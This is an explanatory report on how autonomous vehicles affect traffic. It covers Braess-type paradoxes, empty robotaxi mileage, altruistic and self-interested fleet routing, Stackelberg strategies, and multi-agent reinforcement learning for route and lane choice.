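As the A–B road speeds up, more A–C drivers use it and then continue along the crowded B–C road. The A–B travellers save 8.5 units of time each and the A–C travellers save 4.25. The B–C travellers lose 4.25 each, but there are 90 of them, so total travel time rises by 1.4%. If autonomous vehicles took up half, rather than a quarter, as much road as human-driven ones, the rise would be just under 1%.

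The cause is the uneven spread of automation, not the number of autonomous vehicles. If 10% of travellers on *every* trip adopted autonomous vehicles, and the vehicles saved the same proportion of space on all three roads, the network would have 12.7 units of autonomous traffic instead of 17, and total travel time would fall by 4.4%. If everyone used one, it would fall by 68%. Mehr and Horowitz suggest that early adoption could be concentrated among A–B travellers if they come from a high-income neighbourhood.

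The paradox can also occur when every traveller has the same origin and destination, if some roads gain more capacity than others. For example, suppose that full adoption triples the capacity of the connecting link in Braess's network, reducing its travel time at flow f from 10 + 3f to 10 + f, and adds about 10% to the capacity of every other link. The equilibrium travel time then rises from 89.9 to 90.4, even though every road has improved. If only the connecting link improves, it rises to 92.

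Mehr and Horowitz report a larger effect in their version, with total delay rising from 504.3 to 518.6 at a 10% share. The paper lists a doubling of the connecting link's capacity, but these totals fit a fifty-fold increase. They therefore don't reliably indicate the size of the effect on real roads, although the existence of the paradox doesn't depend on them.

Because the gains are uneven, total delay also depends on which vehicles use which road. The same adoption share can therefore have several equilibria with different total delays, so a city could see delay rise or fall at the same level of adoption.

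### When delay cannot rise

Mehr and Horowitz prove that raising the share of autonomous vehicles never increases total delay if all traffic has the same origin and destination and autonomous vehicles raise the capacity of every road by the same proportion. Each autonomous vehicle then uses the same fraction of a human-driven vehicle's capacity on every road. If that fraction is one half, 1,000 vehicles at a 50% share cause the same delay as 750 human-driven vehicles. More automation therefore has the same effect as less demand, and with one origin and one destination, lower demand cannot make the equilibrium trip take longer.

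Each condition matters. With several origins and destinations, reducing the demand for one trip can increase total delay, as in the three-town network. If the capacity gains differ between roads, an autonomous vehicle no longer counts as the same fraction of a human-driven vehicle on every road.

Few cities would meet either condition, because travellers have many origins and destinations and capacity gains depend on speed. Lazar and colleagues suggest calculating the space a vehicle needs as its length plus the distance it travels during its reaction time. For a 5-metre car with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds under human control and 0.5 seconds under automation, the space needed at 108 km/h falls from 50 to 20 metres, which multiplies capacity by 2.5. At 36 km/h it falls from 20 to 10 metres, which only doubles capacity. Fast roads would therefore gain more than slow ones even if every autonomous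 vehicle used the same software.

When the conditions aren't met, delay may rise, but it won't necessarily. Mehr and Horowitz also prove a limit on the rise for any number of origins and destinations and any pattern of adoption, provided the capacity gain is the same on every road. If delay on each road increases linearly with traffic, total delay is at most 4/3 of what it was with human drivers alone, a rise of about 33%. The rise in the three-town network was far smaller, at 1.4%.

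It is an open question how common the paradox would be on real networks. *Hierarchical Traffic Networks* (2026) cites a 2006 proof by Valiant and Roughgarden that Braess's original paradox is likely in a natural model of random networks, so it isn't confined to carefully chosen examples. But that proof concerns human drivers, not uneven capacity gains from automation. In simulations in *Learning to Influence Vehicles' Routing in Mixed-Autonomy Networks* (2023), a learned controller set the gap between autonomous cars separately on each road, much as a variable speed limit sets speed. This prevented Braess-like losses and reduced total travel time. All the results above assume that autonomous vehicles seek their own quickest route, unlike the altruistic vehicles in *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents* (Yi and Wei, 2026).

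### Cruising to avoid paying for parking

The routing models above also hold the number of trips fixed, but autonomous cars can make additional trips with nobody inside, and each one delays other traffic.

Parking gives owners a reason to allow this. Adam Millard-Ball's 2019 paper *The autonomous vehicle parking problem* models cars that drop off their passengers and then pay to park, look for free parking farther away, return home or cruise until their passengers need them again. Cruising costs less per hour when traffic is slow, because the car covers less distance.

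A simple calculation illustrates the incentive. Suppose that driving costs $0.15 a kilometre and parking costs $4 an hour:

| Traffic speed | Cost of cruising for an hour | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | $6.00 | Park |
| 20 km/h | $3.00 | Cruise |
| 10 km/h | $1.50 | Cruise |

Cruising is cheaper than parking when traffic moves slower than about 27 km/h. If enough cars cruise to push traffic below that speed, others have a reason to join them, which slows traffic further and makes cruising even cheaper. The same street could therefore settle into either fast traffic with parked cars or slow traffic with circling ones. In Millard-Ball's game-theoretic analysis, cruising cars benefit from creating congestion together.

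He used a traffic simulation and data from downtown San Francisco to estimate that autonomous vehicles could more than double vehicle travel to, from and within dense city centres. Part of the increase would come from new car trips that people make because they no longer have to pay much for parking. The simulation assumes that autonomous cars serve their owners' interests, and few such cars exist to test it against.

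Robotaxi fleets face a similar choice about what their vehicles do between rides. *The Robotaxi Curb Dilemma* (Hubbard, 2026) reports on a simulation by researchers at two University of California campuses of 1,700 robotaxis serving 68,000 trips a day in San Francisco. When the vehicles could not wait at the kerb, the fleet drove 564,650 kilometres a day, or about 8.3 kilometres per trip served. Allowing them to wait there reduced the distance. Empty mileage therefore depends on both the city's kerb rules and the operator's software.

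### How far robotaxis drive empty

Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service in California, must report its mileage to the state's Public Utilities Commission every quarter. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found that Waymo's cars drove nearly half of their miles without a passenger in the third quarter of 2026. Waymo completed 1,528,823 rides in the state in September alone, so the service is no longer a small trial.

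The share has stayed high as the service has grown. *Millions of Trips, 'Waymo' Empty Miles* (Abdelhalim, 2026) used the same official reports to test whether growth made the fleet more efficient over roughly the first 1,000 days of commercial service. In its report on the study, Streetsblog California (2026) says that the average time vehicles spend empty between passengers has fallen somewhat, to 18 minutes. But it also says that robotaxis and conventional ride-hailing cars both drive almost half their miles without passengers, even though one company controls a whole robotaxi fleet and could in principle plan its routes to avoid this.

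Human-driven services have a lower empty share in some places. Young, Allen and Wang (2026), in *How Much Ridehail Travel Is Deadheading?*, estimated that ride-hailing cars in Toronto drove more than 3 million kilometres a day in 2025, about a third of it empty. At that share, cars drive 1.5 kilometres in total for each kilometre with a passenger, compared with 2 kilometres, a third more, when half the distance is empty. But Toronto and California differ in much more than who is driving, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of automation.

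These figures measure distance, not delay. An empty car on a quiet street at night barely delays other drivers, while one in the evening peak may delay hundreds of people. Abdelhalim notes that the public reports are heavily redacted because operators claim confidentiality, which leaves mainly monthly totals. Those totals don't show where or when the empty miles occurred. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Traffic Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Network with Capped Customer Waiting*, include the empty trip to each pick-up in a theoretical model of congestion and route choice. They prove that the model has an equilibrium but don't estimate the delay in any city.

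The capacity formulas give a rough idea of how much empty running could offset the benefit of shorter gaps. Suppose that 1,000 human-driven cars an hour use a lane, with a two-second gap for each, so that they take up 2,000 seconds of its time. Now 100 of these trips switch to robotaxis with one-second gaps, and each robotaxi also makes an empty trip of the same length on the same road:

| How the 200 robotaxi trips affect the lane | Lane time used (seconds) | Change |
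|---|---|---|
| Short gap behind any vehicle | 2,000 | None |
| Short gap only behind another autonomous vehicle | 2,164 | +8% |
| Same gap as human drivers | 2,200 | +10% |

Even if all 1,000 trips switched to robotaxis, 2,000 robotaxis, half of them empty, with one-second gaps would take up the same 2,000 seconds as before, so empty running would cancel the gain in capacity. If only a third were empty, the trips would need 1,500 robotaxis, which would take up 1,500 seconds. The calculation assumes that robotaxis replace private cars. If they replaced human-driven taxis that were empty just as often, the shorter gaps would be a net gain.

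## A coordinated or altruistic minority among self-interested drivers

An *altruistic vehicle* takes the route that adds least to the total travel time of all vehicles, even if its own trip takes longer. A company that controls many vehicles might instead route them to reduce delay within its own fleet. In both cases, the other drivers still choose their own quickest routes and respond to any road space the controlled vehicles free up. The routing models below assume that all vehicles take up the same amount of road, so they leave out any capacity gained when vehicles drive closer together.

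### How selfish drivers fill the space

Suppose that 30 vehicles per minute travel between two places. A long road always takes 30 minutes. A short road takes 10 minutes, plus one minute for each vehicle per minute that uses it. Selfish drivers put 20 vehicles per minute on the short road and 10 on the long one, so every trip takes 30 minutes. The system optimum, which minimizes the average travel time, puts 10 on the short road and 20 on the long one. Trips on the short road then take 20 minutes, and the average trip takes 26.7 minutes.

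At the selfish equilibrium, one more vehicle on the short road spends 30 minutes travelling and adds one minute to the trips of 20 others, a full cost of 50. On the long road the full cost is only 30, so altruistic vehicles go there. But whenever one of them leaves the short road, a selfish driver moves over from the long road to take its place. This goes on until the long road has no selfish drivers left:

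| Altruistic share | Altruistic vehicles on the long road (per minute) | Selfish drivers on the long road (per minute) | Trip on the short road (minutes) | Average trip (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| 10% | 3 | 7 | 30 | 30 |
| 33% | 10 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| 50% | 15 | 0 | 25 | 27.5 |
| 67% | 20 | 0 | 20 | 26.7 |
| 100% | 20 | 0 | 20 | 26.7 |

In the example, altruistic drivers change nothing until they make up more than 33% of traffic, the share that takes the long road when every driver is selfish. The benefit stops growing once they reach 67%, the share that takes that road at the optimum.

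The flat range exists only because selfish drivers were already using the long road. In the earlier network, where one road always takes 1 unit of time and the other takes x, every selfish driver uses the second road. If 10% of vehicles are altruistic and take the first road, there are no selfish drivers there to switch to the second road and replace them, so the average trip time falls from 1 to 0.91 without a flat range first.

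Braess's network is much less favourable to an altruistic minority. Battifarano and Qian (2023), in *The Impact of Optimized Fleets in Transportation Networks*, describe altruistic vehicles replacing selfish ones on the two old routes while the remaining selfish drivers keep using the connecting link. Four of the six units of traffic were already on the old routes, so nothing improves until the altruistic share exceeds 67%. The optimum requires 100%, because any selfish driver will take the link.

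Simulation results also differ on the effect of small shares of coordinated vehicles. *The Penetration Rate Effect of Connected and Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2019) tested centrally routed vehicles on a Braess network and a larger one, and found that even a small share had a significant effect on overall travel cost. *Mixed-Autonomy Era of Transportation*, a Carnegie Mellon University policy brief by Lin, Yağan and Joe-Wong (2022), reports that the system came close to its optimum with 20–50% of vehicles cooperating. Elsewhere, the brief gives the same range as the share at which cooperation *starts* to work, a much weaker result.

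### When altruistic vehicles help, do nothing or do harm

Yi and Wei look for conditions that predict the outcome on a given network. In their main model, all traffic has the same origin and destination, and a share α of it is altruistic. Human drivers compare travel times, t(f), where f is the flow on a road. Altruistic vehicles also count the delay they add for others, so they compare t(f) + f·t′(f). Travel time on each road is k·fⁿ + b, with the same power n on every road.

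Replacing human drivers with altruistic vehicles cannot raise system cost if no route ends up with more human drivers than before. Yi and Wei prove that this condition always holds on a chain of parallel roads, where every trip passes through the same places in the same order and drivers choose only which road to take from one place to the next.

Altruism has no effect, whatever share of vehicles adopts it, if every route takes equally long when empty. An altruistic vehicle then multiplies the congestion part of each route's travel time by n + 1 and adds the same constant for every route, so it ranks the routes exactly as a selfish driver would. A fully altruistic population produces the system optimum, so the selfish equilibrium is already optimal.

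The condition for harm applies when altruistic vehicles are a small share of traffic and delay rises linearly with flow. Suppose that, if no one else changed routes, a vehicle would add least to total travel time by taking a route that human drivers don't use because it is too slow. Altruistic vehicles will take that route. Total travel time rises if the extra time they spend exceeds the time that everyone else saves after changing routes in response.

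Yi and Wei's example is a version of Braess's network with an additional direct road, which takes 18.3 plus its flow. Total demand is 1. Solving their equations shows why altruism backfires:

1. Without altruistic vehicles, human drivers spread over three routes, each taking 13.89, and leave the direct road empty.
2. An altruistic vehicle that moves to the direct road lengthens its own trip by 4.41.
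3. If nobody else changed route, the move would save other drivers at least 4.89 in total, so it looks worthwhile.
4. The other drivers do change route, and their actual saving is only 4.38.

System cost therefore rises by about 0.03 for each unit of traffic that moves. In Yi and Wei's calculation, it keeps rising until the altruistic share reaches about 5%, but only from 13.892 to about 13.905, an increase of less than 0.1%. When they gave the direct road a travel time of 11 plus seven times its flow, altruistic vehicles lowered system cost overall, though it stayed flat over some ranges of the altruistic share.

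The example proves that good intentions do not guarantee better traffic, but it gives little indication of how much harm to expect on real roads. Yi and Wei also cite a more general proof by Brown and Marden that if a rule of this kind ignores the network's layout and improves traffic on some networks, it must make traffic worse on others.

### Lane choice where traffic streams cross

Drivers can also cancel the effect of altruistic vehicles by changing lanes. Wang, He and Li (2026), in *When Altruism Meets Autonomy*, studied weaving ramps, where a motorway entrance and exit are so close together that joining and leaving vehicles cross paths. Drivers going straight on in the lane beside the ramp can stay there or move to the next lane to avoid the conflict. Wang and colleagues fitted a model of this choice to 415 traffic simulator runs and checked it against 320 more.

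In the cases analysed, selfish drivers change lanes too often. Each driver who moves over avoids the conflict near the ramp but slows vehicles in the other lane and gets in the way of those trying to exit. A central controller therefore tells altruistic vehicles to stay in their lane. This makes the lane more crowded, so selfish drivers who would have stayed move over instead, and the number of vehicles in each lane remains the same.

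In the numerical example, system cost was flat until about 60% of the vehicles with a choice were altruistic, fell until that share reached about 70%, and was flat again after that. The thresholds have the same meaning as in the two-road example. The first is the share of drivers who would stay in the lane if everyone were selfish, and the second is the share who would need to stay to minimize system cost. Between the two thresholds, the cost to the altruistic vehicles rose significantly.

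When Wang and colleagues included several types of driver, from selfish to fully altruistic, total delay changed in steps as adoption rose. On each flat step, only one type was still split between the lanes, and it adjusted to cancel any change by the others. In one comparison, this variety raised the adoption share needed for the first improvement from about 65% to about 75%. Vehicles that gave some weight to their own delay also did not reach the optimum, even at high adoption.

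These percentages apply only to vehicles going straight on in one lane, so they aren't shares of all traffic. The model also leaves out queues and is unsuitable for heavily congested ramps. Still, it helps explain why the results differ so much from those for stop-and-go waves, where one controlled car among 21 smoothed traffic on a single-lane ring. The drivers behind that car could not respond by going around it.

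### Fleets that count only their own delay

A robotaxi company has little reason to save time for its competitors' passengers. If it minimizes its fleet's total travel time, it compares t(f) + f_c·t′(f) across routes, where f_c is the flow of its own vehicles. It therefore counts the delay its vehicles cause one another but ignores the delay they cause everyone else. Navigation apps could behave the same way if they coordinated routes to lower their users' average trip time.

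On the two roads above, such a fleet has the same first threshold as altruistic vehicles but helps less beyond it:

| Share of traffic under control | Average trip with altruistic vehicles (minutes) | Average trip with a self-interested fleet (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 30 | 30 |
| 50% | 27.5 | 28.5 |
| 67% | 26.7 | 27.5 |
| 83% | 26.7 | 26.9 |
| 100% | 26.7 | 26.7 |

In *On the impact of coordinated fleets size on traffic efficiency*, Toso, Parise and colleagues (2024) explain the flat range, where fleet size doesn't affect system cost, for any network with one origin and one destination. A fleet changes nothing as long as independent drivers also use every route it uses. In an example with three parallel roads, the fleet had to make up about 25% of the traffic before system cost changed. Toso and colleagues also prove that, on parallel roads and under some conditions on the delay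 curves, a larger fleet never raises system cost.

Independent drivers get most of the benefit. When the fleet in the two-road example has 67% of the traffic, independent drivers take 25 minutes and fleet vehicles average 28.75. *Coalitions in nonatomic network congestion games* (Wan, 2012) proves more generally that, on parallel roads, coalitions shorten everyone's average trip, but independent drivers have shorter trips than coalition members, and smaller coalitions have shorter trips than larger ones. Members who can choose freely therefore have a reason to leave, even though they are all better off than they would be without the coalition.

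#### How a fleet can make the network worse

The guarantee for parallel roads fails when traffic has several origins and destinations. Battifarano and Qian give an example with two separate roads. If we measure traffic in thousands of vehicles and travel time in minutes, Road 1 takes 50 minutes plus one minute per thousand vehicles, and 13,000 vehicles have to use it. Road 2 takes 10 minutes per thousand vehicles, and 2,750 have to use it. Another 1,000 vehicles can use either road.

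With selfish drivers, all 1,000 choose road 2, where the trip takes 37.5 minutes compared with 63 on road 1. This is also the system optimum. Now a company takes control of all 2,750 vehicles that must use road 2, 1,000 of those that must use road 1, and 50 of those with a choice. It moves the 50 to road 1:

| Vehicles | Number | Change per trip (minutes) | Total change (vehicle-minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
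| Fleet, moved to road 1 | 50 | +25.55 | +1,277.5 |
| Fleet, already on road 1 | 1,000 | +0.05 | +50 |
| Fleet, staying on road 2 | 2,750 | −0.5 | −1,375 |
| Independent, road 1 | 12,000 | +0.05 | +600 |
| Independent, road 2 | 950 | −0.5 | −475 |

Fifty of the fleet's passengers lose 25 minutes each, but moving them frees up the road where most of its other vehicles are, so the fleet saves 47.5 vehicle-minutes in total. Independent drivers lose 125 vehicle-minutes, so total travel time rises by 77.5, or less than 0.01%. The company moved its vehicles to a road where they would delay few of its own vehicles but many independent drivers.

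The fleet in this example makes up 23% of the traffic, but its size alone does not determine the outcome. If the company controlled all the traffic, its own delay would be the total delay on the network, and it would leave the 50 vehicles where they were.

#### The price of collusion

*The effect of collusion in congestion games* (Hayrapetyan, Tardos and Wexler, 2006) introduced a measure for such losses, the *price of collusion*. It is the system cost at the worst equilibrium after some agents form coalitions, divided by the cost at the worst equilibrium without coalitions. A value above 1 means that coordination within groups has made the whole network slower, an effect that the price of anarchy cannot isolate.

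Hayrapetyan and colleagues proved that coalitions do not increase total delay on parallel roads. Bhaskar, Fleischer and Huang, in *The Price of Collusion in Series-Parallel Networks*, extended the result to networks built by joining roads end to end or side by side, provided that all traffic has the same origin and destination and that delay curves are convex. They note that with several origins and destinations, coalitions can increase total delay (a price of collusion above 1), even if the delay on each road rises linearly with flow.

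The known losses with linear delay are modest. *Stackelberg Strategies and Collusion in Network Games with Splittable Flow* (Harks, 2010) reports that the worst example known at the time had a price of anarchy of 1.34, just above the limit of 4/3 for independent drivers, and that the proven upper bound was 1.5. Harks also shows that on parallel roads with any convex delay curve, if a few fleets together control all the traffic, the price of anarchy is at most the number of fleets.

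Real companies may not even minimize their own vehicles' delay. Hou and colleagues model ride-hailing companies that maximize profit and charge partly by travel time. A slow trip ties up a vehicle but also brings in a higher fare, so how much a company gains from avoiding congestion depends on its prices.

### Stackelberg routing and the share needed for the optimum

In *Stackelberg routing*, a leader chooses routes for some of the traffic first, anticipating how selfish drivers will respond. Yi and Wei's altruistic vehicles instead take everyone else's routes as given. Yi and Wei prove that, for convex delay curves, putting these vehicles under one controller that makes the same assumption leads to the same equilibrium. A Stackelberg leader could avoid the loss in their example by leaving the direct road empty. It can always send its vehicles along the routes they would have taken as selfish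 drivers, so with an accurate model it never needs to increase total travel time.

The leader still has to decide which of its vehicles take the slow roads. One strategy, called SCALE, calculates the system optimum and divides the leader's vehicles among the roads in the same proportions. If the leader controls half the traffic in the two-road example, SCALE sends 5 vehicles a minute along the short road and 10 along the long one. The 15 selfish drivers all take the short road, and the average trip stays at 30 minutes. Another strategy, Largest-Latency-First, starts with the road that is slowest at the optimum and fills each road to its optimal flow before moving to the next. It sends all 15 of the leader's vehicles along the long road and lowers the average to 27.5 minutes.

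Harks reports the guarantees that Tim Roughgarden proved for Largest-Latency-First on parallel roads. With a controlled share α, the price of anarchy is at most 4/(3 + α) if delay rises linearly, and at most 1/α for any delay curve:

| Share under the leader's control | Bound with linear delay | Bound with any delay curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.29 | 10 |
| 25% | 1.23 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.14 | 2 |
| 75% | 1.07 | 1.33 |

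Controlling 10% of the traffic barely improves on the ordinary bound of 1.33 for linear delay. With steeper delay curves, where selfish routing can be arbitrarily bad, controlling even a small share makes the loss finite on some networks. But for any share below 100%, there are other networks with one origin and one destination on which no strategy achieves a fixed bound. Finding the best strategy is also computationally hard, even on parallel roads.

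The share needed to reach the optimum is easier to work out on parallel roads. Selfish drivers will stay only on the road that is quickest at the optimum, so the leader must control every vehicle on the slower roads. In the two-road example, this is 20 of the 30 vehicles, or 67%.

Battifarano and Qian instead calculated the smallest *self-interested* fleet that would bring a network to its optimum. It was 33% of vehicles on a network based on Sioux Falls and 83% on one based on Pittsburgh. Such a fleet would need no subsidy, since it reaches the optimum while minimizing its own travel time. But these figures are for a fleet whose trips have the right mix of origins and destinations. In Pittsburgh, most origin-destination pairs had only fleet vehicles or only independent drivers, and the fleet was concentrated on motorways and main roads. A company with the same share of traffic but customers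 who make different trips might not reach the optimum.

### Judging a pilot at low adoption

A pilot with 10% altruistic vehicles on the two roads above would not change anyone's travel time, although the same routing rule would shorten the average trip by 11% at a share of 67%. An evaluator who looked only at travel times in the pilot might wrongly conclude that the rule doesn't work. But a null result isn't a reason to expand the pilot either, because the rule would have no effect at any share on a network where all routes take equally long when empty.

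Counting vehicles on each route would help tell these cases apart. If selfish drivers leave the long road as altruistic vehicles join it, the pilot is changing routes even though delay stays the same. The number of selfish drivers still on that road shows how many more altruistic vehicles are needed to reach the first threshold. On a real network the estimate would be rougher, since drivers have many routes and demand changes from day to day.

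A small pilot may also make altruism look easier to sustain than it is. When 10% of vehicles are altruistic, both roads take 30 minutes, so those vehicles lose no time by choosing the long one. At 50%, their trips still take 30 minutes, while selfish drivers take 25. Participants would have longer trips than other drivers once the scheme began to work, and some might leave unless they were paid to stay.

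A commercial fleet's own trip times are a poor measure of success. In Battifarano and Qian's example, they would improve slightly, while most of the loss fell on independent drivers on another road. A pilot would need to measure those drivers' travel times too. Even then, it would be very unlikely to detect changes as small as the 0.01% in that example or the 0.1% in Yi and Wei's, because daily variation in traffic is far larger.

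## Controllers that learn at the same time

The vehicles and signals described so far mostly follow known rules, such as taking the quickest route or serving the movements with the highest pressure. Many newer controllers learn their rules by trial and error instead. When several of them learn on the same roads at once, each one changes the traffic that the others are learning from. They may settle on poor choices even when the same outcome is best for each controller and for the network.

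### How other learners move the target

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent observes the current situation (the *state*), takes an action and receives a number (the *reward*) that scores the result. Over many attempts, called *episodes*, it adjusts its *policy*, the rule that selects an action in each state, to collect more reward. It also has to explore, which means sometimes trying actions that look worse in order to find out whether they are better.

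A vehicle that makes one trip a day could learn its route by keeping an estimate of the travel time on each road. After every trip, it moves the estimate for the road it used one tenth of the way towards the time it measured. If conditions stay the same, an estimate that starts 20 minutes too high is 2 minutes too high after 22 trips on that road. But if other vehicles change their routes during those 22 trips, the estimate combines travel times from before and after the change.

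*Independent learners* each learn from their own reward and treat the other agents as part of the environment. That environment changes whenever another agent updates its policy, so an agent's best action may change before the agent has learned it.

Suppose a short road crosses a long one, and vehicles on the short road must give way. The long road takes 66 seconds. The short road takes 53 seconds plus a wait of 4 seconds for every vehicle on the long road. Twelve human drivers always use the short road, while the autonomous vehicles at first choose a road at random each day.

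- A single learning vehicle measures 53 seconds on the short road and 66 on the long one, so it settles on the short road.
- With ten learning vehicles, each has an average of 4.5 others on the long road, so the short road takes 53 + 18 = 71 seconds. The long road now looks better, and as vehicles move to it, the short road becomes even slower.
- Once all ten use the long road, a vehicle that went back alone would take 53 + 36 = 89 seconds.

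The autonomous vehicles end up taking 66 seconds and the human drivers 93, although everyone could have taken 53. If the human drivers could also switch, they would join the long road and everyone would take 66 seconds. That pattern is a user equilibrium, and so is the better one with everyone on the short road. The vehicles measured the short road while the others were still experimenting with the long one. Selfishness alone doesn't explain the loss, because the better pattern is also best for each vehicle.

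With a 4-second wait, the long road starts to look better when eight vehicles learn at once, and with a 10-second wait, four are enough. If the vehicles started on the short road and learned one at a time, each would find the short road quicker and stay there. But once everyone had moved to the long road, learning one at a time would not bring them back, because no vehicle could save time by switching alone.

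### Ten vehicles on two routes

The example simplifies a network from *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions Can Harm Urban Traffic* (Psarou, Akman and colleagues, 2025), which simulated 22 drivers choosing between two crossing routes. Vehicles on the shorter route give way to those on the longer one. The network has two equilibria, one on each route. Trips average 53.1 seconds in the equilibrium on the shorter route and 65.9 seconds (24% more) in the equilibrium on the longer route.

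All 22 drivers were human at first and learned their routes until traffic settled into an equilibrium. Some then switched to autonomous vehicles that learned to minimize their own travel time, while the remaining human drivers kept their routes. A single learning vehicle found the best route, but when ten were learning together, only two of the seven standard algorithms found the solution. Some methods began to have trouble with about four learning vehicles.

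The two methods that succeeded were IPPO (independent proximal policy optimization), which trains each vehicle separately, and MAPPO, a related method that uses information about all the vehicles during training. VDN and QMIX, which also pool information during training, failed, so pooling was neither necessary nor sufficient for success. Both successful methods limit how much a policy can change in one update, so each vehicle has to adapt to slower changes in the others' behavior. This is a plausible explanation for their success, but it has not been proven.

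Training ran for 8,000 episodes, each representing one day's commute, or about 22 years of daily travel. Psarou (2026), in *Optimizing Urban Route Choice for Autonomous Vehicles using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, notes that even the algorithms that succeeded needed the equivalent of several years of commuting. On real roads, the algorithms' poor choices would delay passengers and other drivers throughout training.

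The first experiment was also easier than real traffic, since departure times were fixed and the human drivers did not respond. In later tests on the same two routes, where departure times varied and the human drivers could adapt, the autonomous vehicles failed to reach the best solution even after extensive training. They failed again in a simulation of Ingolstadt, Germany, where travel times became unstable. The Ingolstadt result is better evidence of unreliable learning than of any particular delay, because travel times can be unstable without being longer on average.

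The two-route network is unusual because the best pattern for each vehicle is also the system optimum. Its price of anarchy is still above 1, since drivers can get stuck in the worse equilibrium, but nobody has to accept a longer trip to reach the better one. On most networks, even vehicles that learned perfectly would face a conflict between shortening their own trips and shortening everyone's, and poor learning could add to the resulting delay. Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Vehicles need Social Awareness to Find Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found that rewarding vehicles partly for their effect on others sped up learning on the two routes, so the choice of reward can matter even where interests don't conflict.

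### Larger networks and training off the road

This example, with two routes and 22 vehicles, is much simpler than a real city. A city has many routes, and a few vehicles that are still learning might have no noticeable effect on anyone else. But larger networks also make learning harder, because the number of possible combinations of choices grows quickly with the number of vehicles and routes.

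Tests on real road layouts suggest that scale does not solve the problem. *URB* (2025), a benchmark for learned route choice, covers 29 real-world networks with realistic demand. Even after long, resource-intensive training, the best available multi-agent algorithms rarely outperformed human drivers. *Urban Routing Benchmark for RL-equipped Connected Autonomous Vehicles*, a slide presentation on the benchmark by Akman, Psarou and colleagues, considers a city where about 40% of drivers hand their route choice to a shared policy. On three real networks, after 6,000 training episodes (more than 16 years of daily trips), many algorithms barely beat random route choice.

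These results only partly answer the objection. A fleet that did no better than the human drivers it replaced would be a waste of effort, but it would not make traffic worse. The benchmark also shares its authors and much of its approach with the two-route study, so it is not an independent replication.

A second objection is that companies could train a policy in simulation and freeze it before release, instead of training vehicles on live streets. Psarou, Akman and colleagues reply in *Position*, the later version of their paper, that no accurate models of human route choice exist. Real city traffic may therefore be quite different from the simulated traffic a policy was trained on. Training in the city could destabilize traffic, and human drivers would adapt to the vehicles in unpredictable ways.

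That reply shows why simulation may not be enough, but companies have alternatives to letting every vehicle experiment in traffic. A company could observe how drivers respond to its current vehicles, improve its simulation, release new policies in stages and withdraw any that did worse than ordinary navigation. Staged releases would also keep most traffic stable while the company measured the effect. This would work less well if several companies updated their fleets in the same weeks, since none could tell whether its own update had caused a change.

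The argument also depends on the assumption, stated by Psarou and colleagues, that autonomous vehicles will use multi-agent reinforcement learning to choose routes. A navigation program that compares current travel times doesn't need thousands of days of trial and error, though it has other weaknesses, such as sending many vehicles to the same road. The experiments are therefore a warning about a method that companies might adopt, not evidence of how existing fleets affect traffic.

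Vehicles can also coordinate by planning. Kurbanov, Kubíková and colleagues (2026) simulated agents that plan routes cooperatively, using a city-scale model of Ingolstadt and a second large scenario. Cooperative planning improved travel time and fuel use by about 30%, with larger gains as more agents took part. It also outperformed a central system that rerouted vehicles in reaction to traffic. The 30% figure isn't comparable with results from the learning experiments, which used a different model of Ingolstadt and a different baseline. But the study suggests that having many automated vehicles on a city network is not itself the problem. These vehicles planned around one another, whereas independent learners have to discover the effects of one another's choices through repeated trips.

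### When self-interested learning helped other drivers

Chen and colleagues got a much more favourable result when they trained autonomous vehicles to choose lanes. They simulated a three-lane ring road 1,000 metres long, with autonomous vehicles making up 25%, 50% or 75% of the traffic, at four traffic densities. A learning vehicle could move left, move right or stay in its lane, while a standard car-following model controlled its speed and its distance from the vehicle ahead.

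The reward at each step was:

reward = w₁ × own speed − w₂ × (1 if the vehicle changes lane, otherwise 0)

The weights w₁ and w₂ set the importance of speed and of avoiding lane changes. The formula does not include the speed of other vehicles. All the autonomous vehicles used one shared neural network, as if they belonged to the same company. Training took 2,000 episodes, and rewards generally levelled off after about 1,500.

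Learned lane changes raised the maximum flow by 90 vehicles an hour per lane when autonomous vehicles made up 25% of traffic, 130 at 50% and 98 at 75%. Each increase is relative to the same mix of vehicles with the autonomous ones following the simulator's standard lane-changing rule.

Chen and colleagues propose the following mechanism, and the simulated movements are consistent with it:

1. The penalty makes autonomous vehicles change lanes less often, which makes it easier for other vehicles to do so.
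2. The speed reward encourages the autonomous vehicles to occupy lanes they prefer and to form platoons there. In one typical run, they chose the middle and left lanes.
3. Human-driven vehicles respond by changing lanes more often, and more of them move to the right lane.
4. The two types become more separated, so autonomous vehicles follow one another more often and the traffic needs less road space.

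The last step works because of the gaps the simulation assumes. A human-driven vehicle stays at least 1.5 seconds behind any other vehicle. An autonomous vehicle stays 1.25 seconds behind a human-driven one but only 1 second behind another autonomous one. If a share α of the traffic is autonomous and the types mix at random, a share α(1 − α) of all vehicles are autonomous and follow a human-driven one. Perfectly sorting vehicles by type would shorten each of these vehicles' gaps by 0.25 seconds. At a 50% share, the average gap would fall from 1.3125 to 1.25 seconds.

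The same calculation for all three shares gives gains of a similar size to those in the simulation:

| Autonomous share | Calculated gain from perfect sorting (vehicles an hour per lane) | Simulated gain in maximum flow |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 86 | 90 |
| 50% | 137 | 130 |
| 75% | 128 | 98 |

The calculation ignores the length of the vehicles, and including it would make the gains smaller. The agreement is therefore only rough, but it supports the claim that sorting can produce a gain of this size. The result also depends heavily on the assumed gaps. If autonomous vehicles kept the same distance from every vehicle, sorting would save no road space in this calculation.

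#### How far everyone benefits

The claim that all road users benefit needs some qualification, because autonomous vehicles were slightly slower in some scenarios with learned lane changes than with the standard rule. Chen and colleagues count a scenario as a success if neither human-driven nor autonomous vehicles lose more than a small percentage of their average speed. Human-driven vehicles met this test in every scenario with a tolerance of 1%, but autonomous vehicles needed a tolerance of 4%, or up to 1.5 mph. Chen and colleagues attribute the slowdowns to variation in the simulation and consider them acceptable.

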